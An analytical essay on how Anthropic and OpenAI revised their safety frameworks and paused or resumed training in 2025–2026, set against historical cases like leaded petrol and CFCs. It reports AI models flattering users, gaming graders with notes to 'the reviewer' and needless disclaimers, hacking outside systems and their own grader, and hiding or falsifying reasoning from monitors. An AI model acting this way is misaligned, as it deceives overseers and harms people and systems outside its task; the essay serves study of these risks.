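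**Regulation and liability.** Regulation, or the expectation of it, contributed to the end of leaded petrol and CFCs, and the 2026 ban on gain-of-function funding was entirely regulatory. Liability mattered most for Instagram. Neither fully replaces argument, however. American officials restricted CFCs in aerosols because Molina and Rowland's reasoning had persuaded them, so an argument that fails to persuade a developer may still influence it by persuading a government.

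**Visible accidents.** The deaths at the Bayway refinery, the errors at American laboratories in 2014 and the ozone hole each came shortly before a change of course. An accident can help a risk argument without proving it. The Bayway deaths revealed little about the danger of lead in street dust, and scientists had not yet established the cause of the ozone hole when it alarmed the public.

Researchers who were persuaded of the risks stopped the early recombinant DNA experiments and the plans for mirror life without an accident, a lawsuit or a law forcing them to. Instagram staff who were also persuaded could not keep even a temporary ban in place, probably because they needed Zuckerberg's consent, whereas Berg and Adamala could end their own experiments.

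Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations. Five possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and most of the cases involve several causes at once. Two successes also don't establish that conviction works when insiders have authority. If such people stopped only 22% of the time, two out of two would still stop about 5% of the time, and the way the cases were selected makes the evidence weaker than that calculation suggests.

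Even a few cases can disprove a sweeping claim. Mirror life and the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research show that developers sometimes stop without a visible disaster, and leaded petrol shows that they may ignore an available substitute.

Nearly every row fits the explanation that developers stop once they have little to lose by stopping, but this is too easy to say afterwards, when any decision to stop can look as if it required little sacrifice. A fair test would select warnings without knowing how they ended and estimate, before each decision, how much the developer would lose by stopping. For example, a researcher could take every warning that one regulator or funding agency received in a given year and follow each for a decade.

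## Written safety commitments at AI companies and the argument from competition

DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and in 1988 it announced that it would do so. AI companies have made more detailed promises of this kind in safety frameworks, their published policies on which model capabilities require which safeguards. The strictest frameworks commit a company to stop if the safeguards are not ready.

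A written safety commitment is meant to make a company decide early, while stopping is still hypothetical. By the time a dangerous model exists, the company has spent heavily on it and customers are waiting, so motivated reasoning is likely to be strong. If the company has already settled what evidence would count and how it would respond, a risk argument should change the decision as soon as its conditions are met, without anyone having to win the argument again.

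A promise to have sufficient safeguards in place when a model reaches a certain threshold works only if the company can tell when the model has reached it, knows which safeguards would be enough, and finds the promise hard to rewrite.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central pledge: the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstrips the company's ability to follow its own safety procedures.

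The pledge relied on if-then rules. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all three set conditions for halting development if safeguards fell short. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

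The policy changed what Anthropic released. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include automated filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It has since said that it sometimes added these safeguards when it could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold. It therefore acted on much weaker proof than the makers of leaded petrol required. Anthropic says the costs to its operations were reasonable.

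But Anthropic had already begun to revise the rules as they came closer to applying. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company decided in October 2024 that an AI's ability to copy itself and survive independently would prompt more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and the reasons may be good. Still, a company that can revise a requirement just as it falls due is relying on its own judgement, which the written commitment was supposed to replace.

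### Version 3.0

Anthropic's rewritten safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (24 February 2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry. Only the recommendations describe what Anthropic thinks would keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

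Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement of the new version:

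- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act. Policy has instead moved towards competitiveness and economic growth.
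- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The highest standard of security that the research organisation RAND describes, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would defeat the policy's purpose.

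The first two reasons explain why the thresholds failed to persuade other people, but not why Anthropic should drop a promise about its own conduct, since it had dealt with ambiguous tests by adding safeguards. The third reason is more relevant, because a company that must stop until it has certain safeguards, and cannot build them alone, must stop until others help. The 2023 pledge implied this, and Anthropic withdrew the pledge before the situation arose.

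There is a case for withdrawing the promise to pause. If a pause would let careless developers take the lead, keeping the promise could make a catastrophe more likely, and withdrawing it publicly was more honest than breaking it later. But competition was predictable. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that one company might be unable to implement the later safeguards alone, and that it hoped governments would have joined in by then.

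### The appendix on competitors

Version 3.0 retains some promises to delay, but makes them depend on what other companies do. These promises apply to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
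| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A close competitor lacks such an argument, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

The appendix does not spell out the last row, which covers every case the other two do not. It includes the situation Anthropic expects, in which careful and careless developers compete closely. It also includes cases where Anthropic is uncertain about its rivals, because both promises depend on good evidence about them, and rivals have reasons to keep their work secret. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors and a 70% chance of obtaining strong evidence of each one's safety. If those chances are independent, it will have the evidence for all four only 24% of the time.

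If every company adopted the same appendix, two outcomes would be stable. If all of them had strong safeguards and could show it, each would have to keep up with the others, but if none had them, no company would have to go first. Anthropic does promise a "significant effort" to match any improvement by a competitor that it could copy at similar cost, but that effort would not necessarily include delaying anything.

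### What versions 3.1 to 3.4 changed

Version 3.1, dated 2 April, softened the last row of the table. Anthropic now writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. It described this change as mostly a clarification, and the new wording does not commit it to pausing.

Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's management. The trust can now demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk assessments, and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model had to significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Now damage comparable to Covid-19 is enough, but the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is harder than giving significant help.

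The threshold for automated AI research has changed the most. In February it was a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Under version 3.4, of 8 July, the threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or if they have plausibly helped to double the pace of progress in a way that suggests further acceleration. The second condition would not be met if AI doubled the pace but other obstacles halved it, leaving progress constant. Anthropic excludes this case because such a trend might simply continue, and it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

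That is a sensible thing to detect, but the definition also determines when a model counts as highly capable, and therefore when the promises to delay apply and when Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted report. None of the four revisions restored the 2023 pledge.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI that gives their own views, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. They write that the old version defined the safeguards required to keep risk at an acceptable level, and that Anthropic had committed to pause.

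In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a Wall Street Journal headline reporting that Anthropic had dialled back its commitments. He writes that blaming competition oversimplifies the story but "doesn't seem wrong". He reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Many expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

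People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Another participant replied that employees had explicitly said the company was binding itself more than a dozen times, and had invited that participant to hold the company to it.

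Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, so changing it was within the rules. But whether a company breaks a promise or cancels it beforehand makes little difference, because either way the promise does not constrain the company when it is needed. The change also makes Anthropic's next promise less credible, so rivals who might have paused if they trusted Anthropic to do the same now have less reason to rely on it.

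### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm in three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which poses unprecedented dangers, also needs them during development. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

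A separate clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

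This clause is stricter than Anthropic's appendix in one way, because OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place when it is unsure about a rival. But the clause only requires safeguards to be better than the rival's, so one reckless company could lower the minimum for every company that used the same clause. OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so competitors can influence its ordinary decisions.

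The argument from competition is stronger for some dangers than for others. If anyone can already download a model that helps to design weapons, a second, better-guarded model may add little danger, since criminals will use the first. But if the concern is that a model will escape human control, each new model is another source of danger, so a rival's recklessness does not justify taking less care.

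In the February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### The rewriting of August 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its safety framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical hacking abilities. It did not announce that it was rewriting the framework until 18 August.

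OpenAI paused some AI training without waiting for proof. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any AI development because of safety concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training on models meant for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. Some work on Astra met new security requirements and continued, while much of the rest stayed on hold.

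This kept the promise only if the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard. The framework leaves that decision to OpenAI's leadership, so the company could write the standard after the model existed and then decide that it had complied. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra reached the Critical level. It still planned to release the model, but to limit the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

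The framework also depended on OpenAI knowing what its models could do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had underestimated another unreleased model and so was not monitoring it when it broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains its most capable models with tools. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, so rivals who skip it can do more with the same hardware.

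Who does this work is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Risk reports as a new kind of answer

Version 3.0 replaced the pledge to pause with, among other things, a duty to explain. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report in which it argues how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. The report resembles a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

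A risk report puts the burden of proof on the developer. Joseph Aub wanted the makers of leaded petrol to bear the same burden in 1925. The company must set out its evidence, so critics can see why it is unconvinced and challenge particular steps in its reasoning. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make its own contribution look small.

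Anthropic must also include the argument from competition in the report. If it believes the industry's risk is high and goes ahead partly because others would anyway, it must publish a comparison with its rivals and describe what it has done to seek regulation. Where this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. In other cases, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate, so the developer still judges its own argument.

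In August 2026 Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But the company concedes in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

According to the policy, a developer's first case about misaligned models will probably be fairly simple and rely heavily on what the models cannot do. That argument weakens as models become more capable, so later cases will need better evidence, such as signs that models are not inclined to deceive.

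The possibility of manipulated tests matters because a reassuring result is weak evidence if the assessment would probably have been reassuring anyway. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and an assessment finds a low risk in 95% of cases where the risk is low but also in 60% of cases where it is high. A finding of low risk then reduces the observer's estimate only to about 14%. If the assessment missed a high risk only 5% of the time, the same finding would reduce the estimate to about 1%.

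METR agreed mainly on the grounds that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, an argument that loses force with each stronger model. Anthropic expects in its own policy that later reports will need better evidence, such as proof that models are not inclined to deceive. The review did show the value of giving outsiders access to nonpublic material, because people who read only the public version would have overestimated how good the monitoring was.

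OpenAI is also moving towards written arguments for safety. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of the most advanced frontier training runs. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

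### Rebuttal, competition or delay

In these documents, companies answer different parts of the risk argument in different ways. They can give a substantive reply to the claim that today's models could cause a catastrophe by escaping control. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, the company may deny in a risk report that the models are capable enough to do so, and critics can then examine the evidence.

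The companies accept that much more capable models could cause serious harm, since they would have no reason to define thresholds for abilities they considered harmless. Anthropic responds to this risk with the argument from competition. Its position is fairly consistent, since it also supports a rule that would bind its rivals. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate.

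The companies have mostly put off deciding what would make more capable future models safe. Anthropic never fully defined its higher safety levels, and OpenAI's 2025 framework left the Critical standard for later. Some delay is reasonable, because nobody can specify every safeguard for a model that does not exist yet. But delay is safe only if the company will stop when a model arrives before its safeguards are defined. Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to do that, and OpenAI is rewriting the document that contains its promise.

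## Staff warnings, incidents and AI companies' decisions in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies leave the hardest judgements to the companies' own leaders, so what those leaders do under pressure matters more than how the policies are worded. If AI companies behave like the developers in the earlier cases, five predictions follow, each with a result that would count against it.

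1. Incidents move companies more than arguments do. Most decisions to stop or delay something will follow a public failure. The prediction fails if half or more do not.
2. Warnings lead to procedures. When staff or critics give a warning without an incident behind it, companies will answer with statements, reviews or proposals for rules. The prediction fails if such a warning alone delays a model.
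3. Staff warnings need outside backing. Staff who cannot stop a project themselves will be unable to change it until resignations, courts or governments add pressure. The prediction fails if their warning is enough by itself, or if a prominent resignation changes nothing.
4. Legal risk suppresses research. Companies that expect lawsuits or a stock market listing will study the dangers of their own models less, or at least publish less about them. The prediction fails if they keep publishing findings that opponents could use against them.
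5. Developers end their own pauses. A pause will last weeks or months and end when the developer considers its safeguards good enough. The prediction fails if the project stays stopped, or if the developer waits for an outsider's approval.

Nobody wrote these predictions down before the events, so they are a weaker test than real forecasts. Also, nearly all the evidence comes from two companies.

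### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward to the model's reinforcement learning based on whether users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check.

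Before the launch, the update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But some of the experts who try out each model before release said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company trusted the favourable data over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the flattery was obvious, and the next day OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

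OpenAI, like Meta, gave more weight to a benefit it could measure immediately than to a harm it could not. But this is a poor example of an ignored argument, because nobody had told OpenAI's leaders that the update flattered users. The testers were mostly worried about its tone and style, and a vague concern is much easier to overrule than a reasoned argument. OpenAI could also correct the mistake easily because it still had the old version. It later promised to block launches based on such concerns even when the user data look good, so testers would need less evidence to stop a launch.

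### Pacing the Frontier and the Astra pause

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

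On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" this work. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

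OpenAI did slow some of its own work that summer. Immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. The two-week training pause followed. On 7 August, OpenAI separately paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. It wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

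OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). On 28 August it restarted the large training run it had been holding back, and on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the Astra pause, it released the model. Selected organisations got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

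The company used the time to build a test that imitated the Hugging Face break-in, with impossible or very hard tasks and tempting but forbidden targets. Its previous model, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. In another test, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. These results are evidence that Astra is safer in those situations, although a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

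### Anthropic's contrary position

On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report in which it argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company was not slowing development broadly, although it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Four days later OpenAI announced its training pause, and commentators said the two companies seemed to have swapped roles.

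On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused too. For several weeks after the summer's incidents, it had stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. This pause had probably begun before OpenAI announced its own. It covered only some of the training, so it was compatible with the claim that Anthropic was not slowing broadly. But outsiders comparing the two companies in mid-August did not know about it.

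Anthropic also said that in February it had discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had begun to cheat. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic said that in April it had frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. The same month its security team redirected about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

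### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger publicly supported him. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

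Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that two things had convinced him that investing in safety was no longer enough and that progress had to slow. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them.

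Both observations became reasons to slow down only when Amodei combined them with an older argument, that a system which is both very capable and badly aligned could cause a catastrophe. The agents had done little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He had already accepted the older argument in January and knew from it which facts would matter, but he did not call for a slowdown until those facts appeared and changed his estimates of how badly models behaved and how soon the capability would arrive.

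Amodei also explained that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so he thought researchers would have learned little from the extra time. This is a substantive reply to those who wanted an early pause, but it applies only to research. Governments could have used the time to write laws and train inspectors, which did not require stronger models. He accepts a similar point about the present, writing that more time for public deliberation would be good.

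He is also explaining his own change of mind, in an account published four days after a damaging resignation. The resignation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had said on 31 August that it would set out its plans on pacing within weeks. But the resignation may still have affected the timing or tone.

Anthropic's only firm promise in the essay was the access for outside evaluators, which is much less than the title suggests. Limits on the speed of progress would come later, through agreements with other companies and then other governments.

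### The reports and proposals of November

Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

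OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that a model can be dangerous even if it is kept internal, and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". It said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The staff's anonymous accounts cannot establish how dangerous the models are, and the people most worried may have been the most willing to talk. But in their replies, neither company denied that the staff were worried or that the problem was unsolved.

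Six days later the leaders of both companies published proposals. In his second essay, Amodei asked for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would need safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In the same text, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

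Neither proposal delayed a particular model. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) writes that Amodei's ideas met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### Scoring the predictions

The table separates changed decisions from statements.

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update | Changed decision |
| February 2026 | Anthropic discards three days of training | Changed decision |
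| April 2026 | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | Changed decision |
| June 2026 | Anthropic calls for a coordinated way to pause | Statement |
| July 2026 | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | Statement |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training after the Hugging Face break-in | Changed decision |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra after a test result | Changed decision |
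| August 2026 | Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | Changed decision |
| September 2026 | Coxon resigns | Statement |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower progress and invites in evaluators | Statement and procedure |
| November 2026 | The companies reply to reports of staff fears | Statement |
| November 2026 | Amodei, Altman and Brockman propose new limits | Statement |

The prediction that incidents move companies more than arguments do was narrowly wrong. Of the six changed decisions, three followed a public failure. The other three, in February, in April and on 7 August, followed something the company had found itself. If OpenAI's two pauses were counted as one decision, incidents would have prompted three of five, and the prediction would have passed.

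All six decisions followed an observation of some kind, never an argument alone. This broader claim deserves less credit because it was easy to make once the results were known, and it understates what arguments did. OpenAI paused work on Astra because its framework specified which hacking abilities would require stricter safeguards, and Anthropic looked for cheating because researchers had long warned that training could encourage it. In both cases people had worked out beforehand what evidence should change the decision, as DuPont did with its promise about CFCs.

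**The prediction that warnings lead to procedures has been right so far.** The July statement is a possible exception, since OpenAI announced its pause three weeks later. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Roon, an X user widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, suggested the pauses were a success for the statement. But OpenAI had imposed its first restrictions immediately after the break-in, which it disclosed a week before the statement appeared, and it cited the break-in and the test results when it explained the pause. The statement may have made pausing easier to defend, but it was probably not the main cause.

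Anthropic delayed the early training of a recent model, which could be another exception. Nothing public shows whether a staff warning, an incident or a routine check prompted the delay.

**The claim that staff warnings need outside backing is half right.** The GPT-4o testers had no outside support and could not stop the launch. But Coxon resigned, attracted an enormous audience and won a senator's support, and by early December no company had publicly delayed a model because of him. One resignation may be too few. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios in August that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused. Several of its safety leaders had already left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. If Freedman is right, the threat of many departures influenced the company, but this is one outsider's opinion.

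By contrast, Anthropic's security team took engineers away from product work in April without needing outside help, because it had the authority to do so. The biologists who ended their own experiments also had the authority to end them.

**The claim that legal risk suppresses research is wrong for Anthropic and unclear for OpenAI.** Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in August when it reported that its filters against help with biological weapons had not covered some of its contractors' conversations for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the risk report. Later that month, Anthropic published an experiment in which it deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own flawed environments. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and gave advice on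 biological weapons to satisfy a grader. A plaintiff's lawyer could use both disclosures against the company.

OpenAI has also published a great deal about its failures, but perhaps not everything. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the company did not report a May 2026 incident to European regulators and has not said whether it reported another from June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law requires may be part of the reason.

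The law can also push companies towards disclosure. American companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks to investors, so hiding a known danger is itself a legal risk. This prediction has failed so far, but it may still prove right. Outsiders learned what Meta had done to its research only through leaks and lawsuits, and they would not yet know if an AI company had quietly cancelled a study.

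**Developers ended their own pauses, as predicted.** OpenAI decided for itself that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic had resumed most of the paused training by 31 August, while its analysis of the incidents was unfinished and the independent review it had promised was still being planned. Neither company needed anyone else's agreement. This does not show that either was careless, since a careful company would also resume work once it had fixed the problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

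OpenAI's pause is also some evidence against the argument from competition. The company publicly stopped part of its training while its closest rival insisted that it had no need to. Replaceability may have mattered little here, because a company whose own models break into other firms can lose customers and face lawsuits whatever its rivals do. The pause also lasted only two weeks, which put little of OpenAI's competitive position at risk, so a year-long pause would be a much harder test.

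### Where the comparison breaks down

Leaders of AI companies make the risk argument themselves, whereas the makers of leaded petrol denied that it endangered the public and Zuckerberg doubted that filters did much harm. Marks wrote that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that they carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If so, better evidence of general danger would do little to change their decisions, because the obstacle arises after they have accepted that the danger exists.

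Marks and the employees who told Axios that executives were out of touch may both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. An executive can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and still underrate a report that one particular model is hard to control. The experiments on the deaf effect concern specific warnings like that report.

Another difference is that the worst harm would reach the developers and their families. This weakens the comparison with DuPont, which expected to pay for little of the illness that PFOA caused. But the difference applies only to the largest catastrophes. Amodei estimates that a group of agents that took over the internet might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The people at the company responsible would survive, and the company might pay for only a small part of the damage. For harms of that size, AI companies have much the same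 incentives as a chemical company.

Speed is the difference that matters most for the predictions. Patterson published his findings on lead 42 years after the fuel went on sale, and it took 14 years for the case against CFCs to persuade DuPont. In AI, a warning about models that attack real systems can go from theory to reported incident within a few years. That gives arguments a better chance of being confirmed before they are forgotten, but it also leaves less time to respond, and tests go out of date. Anthropic said in its August report that it was less confident in its assessment of the unreleased Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements. A study with years of follow-up, like the one the Surgeon General's committee wanted in 1926, would describe models that nobody used any more.

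### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some sceptics think AI companies warn of extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt", and that explanation is less plausible for someone who gave up his job than for executives. Both companies were preparing to sell shares during the summer, at valuations that could exceed $1 trillion, and a reputation for building something immensely powerful and handling it responsibly could help them sell those shares.

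A subtler version of the objection is that the companies ask for rules that would benefit them. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit that applies to everyone protects whoever is ahead when it takes effect, and large companies can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small one. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for this reason.

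The marketing explanation does not account for Anthropic's report that its weapons filters had been off for eleven months, or for the pauses, which had real costs. It predicts that companies will advertise their models' power and hide their own incompetence. The companies' interests explain other conduct much better. In September, after customers complained about refusals, Anthropic adjusted its safeguards to interrupt 85% fewer medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Many of those interruptions were probably false alarms, so the change need not have made the models more dangerous, but Anthropic made it at customers' request when it was about to seek investors.

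OpenAI's lobbying is harder to reconcile with its proposals. When the company published an earlier set of policy ideas in April, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called them a real improvement. But he also pointed to Leading the Future, a political fund that lobbies for policies the AI industry likes, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports. Brockman, who co-signed the November proposal for limits on superintelligence, was the fund's biggest donor.

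All this bears on whether the companies would accept a binding limit, not on whether AI is dangerous, since a warning can be true even if it is useful to the person who gives it. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may pass AI legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The companies will then have to support or oppose particular bills, and their lobbying will be better evidence of what they want than their essays are.
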